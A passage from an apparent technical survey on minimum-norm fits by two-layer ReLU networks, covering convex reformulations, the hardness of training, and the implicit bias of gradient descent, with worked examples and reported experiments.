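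With a skip connection, the runs that classified every training point correctly ended at or very near the global minimum. Without one, the best runs also reached the minimum, but the average run usually ended well above it. Penalising the biases brought the number of kinks to the minimum of $r-1$ or close to it, especially with a skip connection. Without that penalty, the networks typically had more.

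The comparison leaves out runs that never classified all the training points correctly. These were common only at the smallest width, and more frequent without a skip connection. The initial weights were also chosen to help, with small outgoing weights, large incoming weights, and kinks spread evenly over the gaps between the data points. The experiments therefore support the theory for networks that start with kinks throughout the data and are trained with an explicit penalty.

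## Can the minimum-norm network be found by an algorithm?

For one-dimensional inputs, researchers can compute the minimum-norm fit exactly and compare trained networks with it. With more inputs, the penalised problem is still convex in the network's outputs, but this does not guarantee a fast algorithm. The algorithm also needs a quick way to improve a candidate or confirm that nothing better exists, and both tasks involve a search over all possible neurons.

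### Adding one neuron at a time

Bach analyses a greedy procedure, the Frank–Wolfe method, which minimises the loss over all functions whose variation norm is at most a chosen limit $\delta$. For squared error, each step works as follows:

1. Compute the current errors $e_i=y_i-f(x_i)$, and find the direction $u$ with $\|u\|\le1$ that maximises $\left|\sum_i e_i\max(0,u\cdot x_i)\right|$.
2. Let $h$ be that neuron with outgoing weight $\delta$, or $-\delta$ if the sum is negative. Replace $f$ with $(1-\rho)f+\rho h$, choosing the fraction $\rho$ that lowers the loss most.

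The new function is a weighted average of two functions within the norm limit, so it stays within the limit too. After $t$ steps the loss exceeds its minimum by at most a constant times $\delta^2/t$.

The earlier example has inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, labels $(3,-4)$ and minimum norm 7. With $\delta=7$, the method starts from zero, picks the neuron $u=(0,1)$ with a negative weight and moves the outputs to $(0,-4)$. It then picks $u=(1,0)$ and moves them to about $(2.26,-2.71)$. These two steps reduce the squared error from 25 to 9 and then to 2.2, but a third step reduces it only to 1.6, because each move towards one neuron shrinks the weight of the other. A variant that re-optimises the weights of all the neurons found so far fits both labels exactly after two steps.

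With many inputs, the hard part is finding $u$. Terms with positive errors are convex in $u$ and terms with negative errors are concave, so their sum can have many local maxima. Bach restates the problem geometrically. Each example with a positive error gives an arrow $e_ix_i$. The sums of these arrows, with each arrow scaled by any factor from 0 to 1, form a convex shape called a zonotope. The examples with negative errors give a second zonotope, built from the arrows $|e_i|x_i$. The maximum in step 1 is the Hausdorff distance between the two zonotopes, which is the farthest that any point of either one lies from the other. For the errors $(3,-4)$, the zonotopes are segments from the origin to $(3,0)$ and to $(0,4)$, and the distance is 4.

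Computing this distance is NP-hard in general, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows one. Approximating it to within a constant factor, which would be enough for the greedy method, is also NP-hard. If every step found a neuron within a factor $\kappa$ of the best, the method would still do at least as well as the best function of norm $\delta/\kappa$. Bach looked for convex relaxations that would be good enough for prediction, did not find any with a polynomial-time guarantee, and left open whether they exist.

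The difficulty extends beyond the greedy method. By standard results in convex optimisation, computing the gauge of a set is about as hard as maximising a linear function over it, and for the neural gauge that maximisation is step 1 of that method.

### Hardness with few neurons

Most hardness theorems concern a different problem, which fixes a small number of neurons and drops the penalty. For a single ReLU, a linear programme can decide whether an exact fit exists, since each positive label fixes the value of $u\cdot x_i$ and each zero label requires $u\cdot x_i\le0$. Deciding this for two ReLUs is NP-hard, according to the survey of earlier results in *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (2021).

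Those proofs need inputs of high dimension. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) proves hardness for two-dimensional inputs when the number of neurons can grow with the problem. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the training data. An exact fit must consist of long flat-topped ridges, each made from four neurons. The data allow each ridge only a few directions, which represent the choices in the puzzle. Because deciding whether zero error is possible is NP-hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error within any constant factor of the minimum unless P = NP.

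### The finite convex programme

Pilanci and Ergen nevertheless gave an algorithm that runs in polynomial time when the dimension is fixed. Froese and Hertrich explain that there is no contradiction, because this algorithm solves the penalised problem and may need as many neurons as there are examples.

We can group neurons by the training inputs on which they are active. For a neuron with direction $u$, this pattern is a diagonal matrix $D$, with 1 for each input where $u\cdot x_i\ge0$ and 0 for the others. The directions that share a pattern satisfy the linear inequalities $(2D-I)Xu\ge0$, and for these directions $(Xu)_+=DXu$, which is linear in $u$. Although there are infinitely many neurons, there are only finitely many patterns $D_1,\dots,D_P$.

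Give each pattern two weight vectors, $p_i$ for neurons with positive outgoing weights and $q_i$ for neurons with negative ones. The programme is

$$\min_{p_i,q_i}\;\tfrac12\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^P D_iX(p_i-q_i)-y\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^P\big(\|p_i\|+\|q_i\|\big),$$

subject to $(2D_i-I)Xp_i\ge0$ and $(2D_i-I)Xq_i\ge0$ for every $i$.

One vector per pattern and sign is enough because neurons of the same kind can merge. If $u$ and $u'$ have the same pattern, so does $u+u'$. Its outputs are the sum of theirs, and its length is at most the sum of their lengths. Any network therefore gives a feasible solution that costs no more. In the other direction, each non-zero $p_i$ becomes a neuron with

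$$w=\frac{p_i}{\sqrt{\|p_i\|}},\qquad a=\sqrt{\|p_i\|},$$

and each non-zero $q_i$ becomes one with the same formulas and a minus sign on $a$. The weight-decay penalty of such a neuron is exactly $\|p_i\|$ or $\|q_i\|$, so the two problems have the same minimum once the network is wide enough. The unsquared norms set whole vectors to zero, and some optimal solution uses at most $n+1$ of the $2P$ vectors.

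The cost of solving the programme depends on $P$. Each training input splits the space of directions $u$ with a hyperplane through the origin, and the patterns correspond to the regions between these hyperplanes. If $r$ is the rank of the data matrix $X$, which is at most $d$, then

$$P\le2\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{n-1}{k}\le2r\left(\frac{e(n-1)}{r}\right)^r,$$

and a standard solver takes at most $O\big(d^3r^3(n/r)^{3r}\big)$ operations. The table shows how quickly this gets out of hand.

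| Rank $r$ | Most patterns for 100 examples | Growth of the cost bound when $n$ doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 64 times |
| 3 | 9,902 | 512 times |
| 10 | about 3.8 trillion | about a billion times |

This was a large theoretical advance, because the previous exact method searched over the patterns of all $m$ neurons jointly and took time exponential in $m$, but it is practical in few cases. Ergen and Pilanci point out that a $3\times3$ convolutional filter takes only nine numbers at a time, which keeps $r$ at 9 or below for images of any size. But the bound then grows as the 27th power of the number of image patches.

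Pilanci and Ergen say that the exponential dependence on dimension cannot be improved unless P = NP, citing *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (Boob, Dey and Lan, 2018). The theorem in that paper is about small networks without a penalty, so Bach's result on the greedy step is more relevant to wide, penalised networks.

### Two perpendicular inputs

With inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, a neuron can be on at both, only the first, only the second, or neither. The last pattern always outputs zero, so the programme has three useful patterns and six vectors. For the labels $(3,4)$ and a vanishing penalty, the solution sets $p=(3,4)$ for the "both on" pattern and every other vector to zero. The sum of the vectors' norms is 5, and the recipe gives a single neuron with $w=(3,4)/\sqrt5$ and $a=\sqrt5$, the same as before.

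For the labels $(3,-4)$ the solution is $p=(3,0)$ and $q=(0,4)$, whose norms sum to 7. Each vector is exactly at the threshold for one of the inputs, so both also satisfy the inequalities for the "both on" pattern. That pattern alone would therefore have been enough to find the solution.

The same holds for any number $n$ of perpendicular inputs of length 1. If a neuron is off at some input, removing the part of $u$ that points along that input shortens $u$ and leaves all the training outputs unchanged. There are $2^n$ patterns, but Ergen and Pilanci show that the programme needs only one of them, with two weight vectors in total, so the exact minimum is easy to compute for such data.

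### Sampling the patterns

When there are too many patterns to list, one can draw random directions and keep only the patterns they produce. Ergen and Pilanci proved that $\frac1\theta\log(P/\epsilon)$ draws find every pattern with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, where $\theta$ is the probability of the rarest one. For the two inputs above, $\theta=\tfrac14$, so 24 draws are enough for 99% certainty. In high dimensions, some patterns are so rare that this number of draws is impractical, and one needs to know how much is lost by missing them.

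In *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, Kim and Pilanci (2024) bound the error from sampling patterns when the data are random. They assume that the entries of $X$ are independent Gaussians, and that $n$ and $d$ are large and in a fixed ratio. Then with high probability a sample of patterns gives an objective at most $C\sqrt{\log 2n}$ times the true minimum, for some constant $C$. The sample must contain at least as many patterns as an optimal network has neurons, and at least some multiple of $\log n$. This is far fewer than all the patterns, but the guarantee is loose, since for 50,000 examples $\sqrt{\log 2n}$ is about 3.4 before multiplying by $C$. The method does better in practice. With 300 examples in ten dimensions, the full programme has on the order of $30^{10}$ variables, but they found that about 30 sampled patterns optimised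 the objective well.

In another approach, Ergen and Pilanci generate patterns from a rank-$k$ approximation of the data matrix. For squared loss, they bound the resulting objective by $(1+\sigma/\lambda)^2$ times the minimum, where $\sigma$ is the largest singular value that the approximation discards. This guarantees an objective close to the minimum when $\lambda$ is much larger than $\sigma$, but the bound becomes useless as $\lambda$ approaches zero, the limit that matters for minimum-norm interpolation.

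On full image data sets, Ergen and Pilanci compared sampled programmes with ordinary training of two-layer networks. Their best test accuracies were:

| Data set | Ordinary training | Convex programme |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54.2% | 56.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.0% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.0% | 26.8% |

I would not put the whole gain down to better optimisation.

The programme used a slightly different penalty on the outgoing weights, which let it treat each class separately. On CIFAR-10, patterns from random convolutional filters did much better than patterns from Gaussian directions, so the sampling method added some knowledge about images. On 90 smaller data sets, the gap between the two methods closed as the networks got wider.

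Recent papers extend this work. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) assumes that most individual weights are zero, which leaves few enough possible patterns for exact convex optimisation to be feasible on large data sets. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) applies sampled patterns to preference learning, in which a model learns from comparisons between responses. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) replaces weight decay with a penalty on the function's steepness and allows repeated patterns, which would be redundant under weight decay because the neurons could be merged.

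None of this removes the worst-case difficulty. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) gives a convex formulation for networks of any depth that does not require listing patterns, but exact training still does not take polynomial time. The hard part is now deciding whether a matrix belongs to a certain convex cone.

### When gradient training reaches the minimum

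Most people train networks by gradient descent, but the convex programme helps to explain where gradient descent can get stuck. Ergen and Pilanci prove that every stationary point of the penalised loss is a global optimum of the programme restricted to the patterns of that network's neurons. If training stops at a stationary point above the global minimum, the network's neurons therefore lack at least one pattern needed to reach that minimum.

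In *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025) asked how wide a network must be to have the right patterns by chance. They divide the space of weights into regions, each with a fixed pattern and a fixed sign of the outgoing weight for every neuron. If the width is at least of order $\min(n^d,2^n)$, up to a logarithmic factor, almost every region contains a global minimum, and every local minimum there is global. The proof uses a coupon-collector argument. Some optimal network has at most $n+1$ neurons, and a random region of a wide enough network almost certainly includes all of their patterns.

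A network with $n$ neurons can attain the minimum norm, but exponentially many neurons may be needed for a random initialisation to land in a region that contains a minimum-norm network. Without a penalty, a width of order $n/d$ is enough to make regions with spurious minima rare. The penalty makes the problem harder because few of the many networks that fit the data have the smallest norm.

In the first version of *Benignity of loss landscape with weight decay requires both large overparametrization and initialization* (2025), Boursier and colleagues tested the theorem on 4 to 16 random points in 2 to 8 dimensions, with labels from a ten-neuron network. They drew 100 regions at random, found the lowest loss in each with a convex solver, and compared it with the global minimum. The share of regions containing a global minimum approached 1 once the width exceeded the number of combinations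 of pattern and sign. For 16 points, that number is 64 in two dimensions and 65,536 in eight. In narrower networks, few regions contained a global minimum, but at most about a tenth contained a spurious minimum. In the rest, the lowest point was on the boundary and was not stationary, so training could continue into a neighbouring region.

Perpendicular inputs are the bad case for gradient descent. If a neuron is inactive on an input at the start of training, it stays inactive on it, because that example contributes nothing to the neuron's gradient and the others move its weights only at right angles to that input. To reach the global minimum, training needs one neuron that starts active on every input with a positive label and another that starts active on every input with a negative label. Boursier and colleagues prove that, for a small enough penalty and hidden weights that start in random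 directions, gradient descent with very small steps misses the global minimum with probability at least $1-m2^{-n^*}$, where $m$ is the number of neurons and $n^*$ is the number of inputs in the larger of the two groups. With 20 labels of each sign and 1,000 neurons, this probability is more than 99.9%. The convex programme, however, needs only a single pattern for these data.

The size of the initial weights also affects whether training finds the minimum-norm network. Boursier and colleagues construct data sets in three or more dimensions on which training from very small weights ends at a network equivalent to one neuron, however wide the network is. While the weights are small, each neuron either turns towards a common direction or switches off at every input. The surviving neurons then grow together and fit the data almost exactly. A small penalty cannot separate them again, even though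 a network whose neurons pointed in more directions would have a smaller norm.

The gap can be calculated for the example by Boursier and colleagues, which has three-dimensional inputs $(1,0,0)$, $\tfrac19(8,-4,1)$ and $\tfrac19(8,4,1)$, with labels $\tfrac45$, $\tfrac79$ and $\tfrac79$. Gradient descent finds the one-neuron fit, which has norm 1. The minimum-norm fit adds two small neurons, each active on only one of the last two inputs, and has norm 0.991, so gradient descent misses the minimum by less than 1%. Boursier and colleagues suspect that such small gaps are common, but they have no general bound. Kim and Pilanci have a bound for Gaussian data, with the same factor of $C\sqrt{\log 2n}$, if less than half of the neurons' initial activation patterns change during training. That assumption fits poorly with very small initial weights, which make neurons change direction a lot.

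Boursier and colleagues also trained 100 neurons on five-dimensional data of this kind, with a penalty strength of $10^{-5}$. When the weights started small, the neurons gathered around a few directions within 1,000 passes through the data, and the final norm was larger than when the weights started large. With large starting weights, the network fitted the data after about 1,000 passes, but its hidden weights still pointed in all five dimensions. They began to simplify towards the minimum-norm solution only after about ten million passes.

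## Does gradient descent reach a minimum-norm network when nothing is penalised?

Without a penalty, all perfect fits have nearly the same loss, so the training path determines which one the network reaches. For a linear model that starts from zero, gradient descent reaches the weights with the smallest Euclidean norm that fit the data perfectly. For ReLU networks, the outcome depends on the loss function, the size of the initial weights and the step size. Many of the theorems concern gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small.

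### Classification and margins

With labels 1 and $-1$ and the logistic loss, scaling up the outputs of a network that classifies every training example correctly always lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction can converge.

The margin of a function is the smallest value of $y_if(x_i)$ on the training data. If $f$ has norm $N$ and margin 1, then $f/N$ has norm 1 and margin $1/N$, so maximising the margin at norm 1 is the same problem as minimising the norm at margin 1. In the four-point classification example, the minimum norm is 6, so the largest margin at norm 1 is $1/6$.

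A linear model $w\cdot x$ shows why training might increase the margin. Once the outputs are large, each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-y_iw\cdot x_i}$. A correctly classified example with output 10 then contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with output 20, so the examples nearest the boundary determine almost all further change in $w$. Bach and Chizat (2022), in *Gradient descent on infinitely wide neural networks*, recount the theorem of Soudry and colleagues that the direction of $w$ converges to the one with the largest margin for its Euclidean length.

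Less is known about ReLU networks of finite width. If gradient flow gets the training loss low enough, it converges in direction to a KKT point of the margin problem, with the biases counted among the weights. Safran, Vardi and Lee emphasise in *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* that this point need not be even a local optimum, but they show that it can still generalise well. When the input is a single number and the labels are the signs of an $r$-neuron network, gradient flow on a sufficiently wide network classifies every training example correctly with high probability. Their earlier-mentioned bound of $32r+67$ straight pieces then applies to the function it reaches, and the number of examples needed for a given test error depends on $r$ but not on the width. Their proof requires very large initial hidden weights, with standard deviation growing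 as $n^2$, so that the kinks barely move until the network has classified the data.

### The largest margin at unlimited width

Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, proved that gradient flow on an infinitely wide network reaches the global optimum of the margin problem, with the variation norm as the measure of size. They make these assumptions:

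- Multiplying all of a neuron's weights by $r>0$ multiplies its output by $r^2$, and the output varies smoothly with the weights.
- The initial neurons point in every direction.
- The loss falls off exponentially for confident correct answers, as the logistic loss does.
- The network can fit any labels on the training inputs.
- Training converges, in the sense that both the examples' shares of the gradient and the distribution of neurons, rescaled to a fixed total size, approach limits.

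The proof relies on neurons growing at different rates. Let $p_i$ be the limiting share of example $i$ in the gradient, and let $h_u(x)$ be the output of a neuron of size 1 with direction $u$. The squared size of a neuron in that direction grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to

$$\sum_i p_i\,y_i\,h_u(x_i).$$

If the limit did not have the largest margin, some other direction would have a higher growth rate than the directions in use. Some neurons start near that direction, so they would eventually outgrow all the others, which contradicts convergence. The numbers $p_iy_i$ are therefore a dual certificate, up to scale.

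If all the neurons start with the same weights, their weights stay identical and they usually miss the optimum, so the result depends on the initial weights. The result also gives no estimate of how many neurons or how much time training needs. Chizat and Bach obtain a rate only for a simpler problem, in which each neuron's direction is fixed and only its size changes. The best margin found in $t$ steps then approaches the largest available one at a rate of $\log t/\sqrt t$. But in high dimensions, covering all the directions in advance can take exponentially many neurons.

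The smoothness assumption excludes the ReLU, though it allows squared ReLUs of the form $\pm\max(0,w\cdot x+b)^2$. For ordinary ReLUs, Chizat and Bach have a partial result that replaces the finite training set with a continuous distribution of inputs and adds a further convergence assumption they call "arguably too strong".

Their experiments nevertheless used 1,000 ordinary ReLU neurons. The first two coordinates of each input fell in one of nine discs, each with a random class, and the remaining coordinates were noise. Training only the outgoing weights gave smooth boundaries, as theory predicts, since it maximises the margin for the kernel norm. Training both layers gave boundaries made of straight segments and a lower test error.

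In another run, with two inputs, the initial weights had a standard deviation of 40. The classifier first approached the largest margin for a kernel norm and, much later, the largest margin for the variation norm. The weights can keep growing under the logistic loss until their initial values matter little, whereas training with squared error stops at the first perfect fit it reaches.

### Squared error from small initial weights

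In 2022 Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion proved in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks* that gradient flow on the squared error can find a minimum-norm fit. The proof assumes that the inputs are perpendicular to each other and of length 1, and that the initial weights have a small scale $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, the final network approaches one with the smallest sum of squared weights among all perfect fits, and hence the smallest variation norm.

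Gradient flow keeps each neuron balanced, just as weight decay does. For a neuron with outgoing weight $a$ and incoming weights $w$, let $D$ be $1/n$ times the sum of $(y_i-f(x_i))\,x_i$ over the inputs where the neuron is active. Then

$$\frac{da}{dt}=D\cdot w,\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=a\,D,$$

so $a^2$ and $\|w\|^2$ both change at the rate $2a\,D\cdot w$, and their difference stays constant. If $|a|=\|w\|$ at the start, this remains true throughout.

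Four perpendicular inputs with labels $(3,4,-5,-12)$, for which the minimum norm is 18, illustrate the rest of the argument. While the weights are tiny, the errors are almost equal to the labels. A neuron with a positive outgoing weight that is active on both positive examples therefore turns towards $(3x_1+4x_2)/4$, a vector of length $5/4$, and then grows like $e^{5t/4}$. A neuron with a negative outgoing weight that is active on both negative examples turns towards $5x_3+12x_4$ and grows like $e^{13t/4}$.

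If the neurons start at size $10^{-6}$, the negative ones reach size 1 at about $t=4.3$ and soon fit the negative labels. Training then stalls near a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero but the loss is not. The positive neurons reach size 1 at about $t=11$ and fit the other two labels. The neurons in use point in only two directions, and their strengths add up to 5 in one direction and 13 in the other, so the network has the minimum norm.

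As in the previous section, this requires one neuron of each sign that starts active on every example of that sign. With random initial directions, such neurons are likely only if the width is exponential in $n$. The proof also needs $\epsilon$ to be exponentially small in $n$, though Boursier and colleagues saw minimum-norm fits with larger values too.

In one experiment, 60 neurons were trained on two points, $(-0.5,-1)$ and $(2,1)$. The bias was treated as the weight on a constant input of 1, which makes the two input vectors perpendicular. The weights stayed near zero for about 5,000 steps, and training stalled again until about step 11,000. The final function has two kinks, although a straight line fits both points. The minimum-norm fit follows that line between the points, but its slope drops from 0.8 to 0.4 outside them. Its norm is about 1.34, compared with about 2 for the full straight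 line.

### When inputs are not perpendicular

The minimum-norm result can fail on other data. In the three-input example in the previous section, training from small weights ends at norm 1 instead of 0.991. Boursier and colleagues expected the result to hold for most other data.

Vardi and Shamir proved in 2021 that no explicit function of the parameters describes the implicit bias in general, even for a single ReLU neuron and even when training reaches the smallest possible loss. Their counterexample has three data points in three dimensions, according to *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They also showed that, for a single neuron, training moves the weights at most twice the distance from the initial weights to the nearest solution.

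The ReLU's flat side causes the difficulty. If a single neuron has a strictly increasing activation, such as the leaky ReLU, each label fixes the value of $w\cdot x_i$, and training from zero ends at the shortest solution, as in linear regression. With a ReLU, a label of zero requires only $w\cdot x_i\le0$, and the example stops affecting $w$ once the neuron switches off for that example, so the final weights depend on when each switch happens.

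Lai and colleagues study typical high-dimensional data, where random inputs are nearly perpendicular. They use gradient descent with finite step sizes to train either one neuron with its outgoing weight fixed at 1, or two neurons with outgoing weights 1 and $-1$. Their result assumes that the effective dimension of the data is at least of order $n^2$ and that the small initial weights make every neuron active on every example. With high probability, the positive neuron then fits all the positive labels and switches off on the negative examples, and the negative neuron does the reverse.

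The trained weights are close to the minimum-norm weights but not equal. If the inputs have typical length $\ell$, the distance between them is of order $\sqrt n/\ell$. A small example shows why they differ. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be perpendicular inputs of length $\ell$ with labels 3 and $-4$, and start a single positive neuron barely active on both. A step of size $0.1/\ell^2$ on half the sum of squared errors adds $(0.3x_1-0.4x_2)/\ell^2$ to $w$. The neuron is now inactive on $x_2$, so later steps don't change the $x_2$ component of $w$. Training ends at $w=(3x_1-0.4x_2)/\ell^2$, but $w=3x_1/\ell^2$ gives the same outputs on the data and has a smaller norm.

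The gap in this example is $0.4/\ell$ and the shortest weights have length $3/\ell$, so the gap stays at 13% of their length as $\ell$ grows. The general bound also shrinks only as fast as the weights, because the bound and the length needed to fit the positive labels are both of order $\sqrt n/\ell$ when the two signs are about equally common. High dimension alone therefore does not make the relative gap vanish. In the example, the relative gap vanishes as the steps get smaller, which agrees with the theorem for perpendicular inputs and gradient flow.

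The theorem is less informative about networks with ordinary random initial weights. In simulations by Lai and colleagues, a single neuron that started inactive on a positive example stayed inactive there, and training got stuck at a poor local minimum. The norm also differs slightly from the variation norm because, with the outgoing weights fixed, each neuron's length is squared.

### Large initial weights and the kernel regime

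A wide network can also fit the data with almost no change to its hidden weights. Suppose the hidden weights start at order 1 and the outgoing weights at order $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the width. The gradient for a neuron's hidden weights has the neuron's outgoing weight as a factor, so it is small, while the gradient for the outgoing weight is of order 1. With the same step size for both layers, training therefore mostly changes the outgoing weights.

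In the kernel regime, also called lazy training, the network behaves like a linear model with fixed random neurons. Gradient descent fits the data exactly with the smallest possible squared change in the outgoing weights. This is equivalent to minimising the kernel norm of the difference between the final function and the initial one.

Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, worked out what this means for networks with a single input. After the subtraction of a suitable straight line from the data, the trained function is within order $1/\sqrt m$ of the function $g$ that fits the data and minimises

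$$\int\frac{\left(g''(x)-f_0''(x)\right)^2}{\zeta(x)}\,dx,$$

where $f_0$ is the initial function. The weight $\zeta(x)$ is the density of initial kinks at $x$ times the average squared incoming weight of the neurons there. To see why it appears, suppose neurons with a kink at $x$ have density $p$ and incoming weights $W$. Changing their outgoing weights by $\gamma$ adds curvature $p\,\mathbb E[\gamma|W|]$. The cheapest way to add curvature $c$ is to make $\gamma$ proportional to $|W|$, and the squared change is then $c^2/(p\,\mathbb E[W^2])$, which equals $c^2/\zeta(x)$.

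The initial distribution thus determines how much curvature counts at each $x$. If the hidden weights and biases are independent standard Gaussians, $\zeta(x)$ is proportional to $1/(1+x^2)^2$, and the same curvature counts 25 times as much at $x=2$ as at $x=0$. If they are uniform over suitable ranges, $\zeta$ is constant on the data. If the initial function is also zero, $g$ is then the natural cubic spline, a standard smooth curve through the points.

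With unpenalised biases and a skip connection, the variation norm is $\int|g''|$ rather than $\int(g'')^2$. If a slope change of $\Delta$ is spread evenly over a distance $h$, $\int|g''|$ equals $\Delta$ whatever the value of $h$, but $\int(g'')^2$ equals $\Delta^2/h$, which grows without bound as $h$ shrinks and the bend becomes a kink. The kernel regime therefore rounds off corners even though their variation norm is small.

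For the earlier data $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(2,1)$, $(3,3)$ and $(4,6)$, the smallest total change in slope is 3. The natural cubic spline has slope $-3/14$ at the left end and $45/14$ at the right, so its slope changes by $24/7\approx3.43$ in total. The spline also dips below zero between the first two points, where every minimum-norm fit is a straight line.

Jin and Montúfar find the same contrast for networks with several input variables. The quantity that training minimises uses the operator $\mathcal R(-\Delta)^{(d+1)/2}$ from the Radon formula for the variation norm, but it integrates the square of the result, weighted by $1/\zeta$, where the variation norm integrates the absolute value. For a suitable uniform initialisation, training changes the function by an affine function plus a combination of the terms $\|x-x_j\|^3$, one for each training input $x_j$.

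Stopping early gives a smoother function. After $t$ steps, the network approximates the spline that minimises squared error plus the same curvature penalty, weighted in proportion to $1/t$.

### Common optimisers on problems with known answers

Most real training starts with weights that are neither very small nor very large. Park, Pelakh and Wojtowytsch therefore trained networks on problems with known minimum-norm fits (*Minimum norm interpolation by perceptra*, 2023).

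They first proved a theorem about training with a vanishing penalty. It assumes that the labels are noiseless values of a function with finite norm and that the biases are unpenalised. As the width $m$ and the number of examples $n$ grow, the penalty strength $\lambda$ must approach zero more slowly than both $1/m$ and $(\log n)/\sqrt n$, as it does with $m=n$ and $\lambda=n^{-1/4}$. The global minimisers of the penalised loss then approach the true function where there are data and minimum-norm functions where there are none. The theorem does not establish whether an optimiser finds these minimisers.

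In one experiment, Park and colleagues trained 200 neurons to fit $|x|$ at 15 points between 1 and 2 and at their negatives. They used gradient descent with and without momentum, Adam, and L-BFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the loss. A fit has minimum norm exactly when it is convex and has slope $-1$ to the left of the gap between the two groups of points and slope 1 to the right. It can therefore have a sharp corner at zero, a flat bottom at height 1 or many shapes in between.

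With initial weights at half the usual scale and no penalty, all four optimisers ended near $|x|$, the fit with the fewest kinks. At five times the usual scale, they often produced non-convex functions, which therefore did not have minimum norm. Weight decay made these functions more convex but worsened the fit to the data. The initial scale and the penalty mattered much more than the choice of optimiser.

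In another experiment, Park and colleagues trained networks of up to 12,000 neurons to equal 1 at the origin and 0 everywhere outside the unit ball, in 3, 15 and 31 dimensions. They then averaged each trained function over all directions. The averaged profiles had nearly the same shape as the known radially symmetric minimum-norm function, but only after the researchers stretched that function by a factor of 1.05 in 3 dimensions, 2.55 in 15 and 3.5 in 31.

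Some stretching is reasonable to expect, because in 31 dimensions the exact solution is almost zero beyond a radius of 0.4, so a wider version fits nearly as well and has a smaller norm. But the factors were chosen by eye for a good match, so the experiment tests the shape of the function more than the size of its norm.

Adam's result shows why the distinction between weights and functions matters. In 31 dimensions, the networks trained with Adam had an averaged profile similar to the others, but their sum of squared weights was about ten times as large. Adam rescales each gradient coordinate separately, so unlike gradient flow it does not preserve the balance between layers, which may explain part of the excess. The functions it learned also varied more with direction, so the averages hide some of the difference.

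### Large steps and flat minima

Gradient descent with large steps is unstable at sharply curved minima. Near a minimum, in a direction where the loss has curvature $\kappa$, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the displacement from the minimum by $1-\eta\kappa$. If $\eta=0.1$ and $\kappa=25$, the factor is $-1.5$, so each step overshoots the minimum and ends 1.5 times as far away. A minimum is stable only if its largest curvature is at most $2/\eta$. During training, the largest curvature often hovers around this limit, a regime called the edge of stability.

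Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, show that stability limits a weighted version of the variation norm. Write each neuron as $a_j\max(0,u_j\cdot x-t_j)$ with $\|u_j\|=1$, merge any that share a crease, and let $R$ be the radius of a ball that contains the inputs. For every stable minimum with training loss $L$, here half the mean squared error,

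$$\sum_j|a_j|\,g(u_j,t_j)\;\le\;\frac1\eta-\frac12+(R+1)\sqrt{2L}.$$

For a perfect fit, the right-hand side is 99.5 at $\eta=0.01$ and about 0.6 at $\eta=0.9$.

The weight $g$ depends on the data. It is the smaller of two values, one for the neuron and one for its mirror image across the crease, each equal to

$$P(\text{active})^2\cdot\mathbb E[u\cdot X-t\mid\text{active}]\cdot\sqrt{1+\|\mathbb E[X\mid\text{active}]\|^2},$$

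where $X$ is a random training input. A neuron that is active on 1% of the inputs gets a factor of $0.0001$ from the first term alone. Changing its weights affects few outputs, so it adds little curvature to the loss even if its own weights are large.

This loophole is much larger in high dimensions. For inputs spread uniformly over the unit ball, $g$ behaves like $(1-|t|)^{d+2}$ near the surface. A neuron with its crease at distance 0.9 from the centre and an outgoing weight of 10 has a peak output of 1. It adds 10 to the ordinary norm but, in ten dimensions, only about $10^{-11}$ to the weighted one. The ball has room for exponentially many such neurons, each active on its own cap. Most of the data are also near the surface, since 65% of the volume of a ten-dimensional ball lies within 0.1 of it.

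A stable network can therefore fit the noise in each cap separately. Liang and colleagues call this "neural shattering" and use it to prove lower bounds on the error. For the worst stable minimum, the generalisation gap (the difference between training error and expected error on new data) shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/(2d+2)}$, up to logarithmic factors, but for some data distributions no faster than $n^{-2/(d+1)}$. They compare this with a rate of about $n^{-1/4}$ in any dimension for functions of small ordinary norm.

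At the faster of the two rates for stable minima, halving the gap takes about 45 times as much data in ten dimensions and about 1,400 times as much in twenty. At the small-norm rate, it takes 16 times as much in either case. The lower bound proves that stable minima are worse above seven dimensions, but not in seven or fewer, where its exponent, $2/(d+1)$, is at least the small-norm exponent of $1/4$.

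In regression with noisy labels, the squared error has the same lower bound of $n^{-2/(d+1)}$ for $d>1$ inputs. The upper bound is $n^{-(d+3)/(2d^2+6d+3)}$ if training fits each label at least as closely as the true function does. With one input, the lower bound is $n^{-1/2}$ and the upper bound is $n^{-4/11}$. An earlier result for one input gave the much faster rate $n^{-4/5}$, but only for the error away from the ends of the data, where stability controls the function well.

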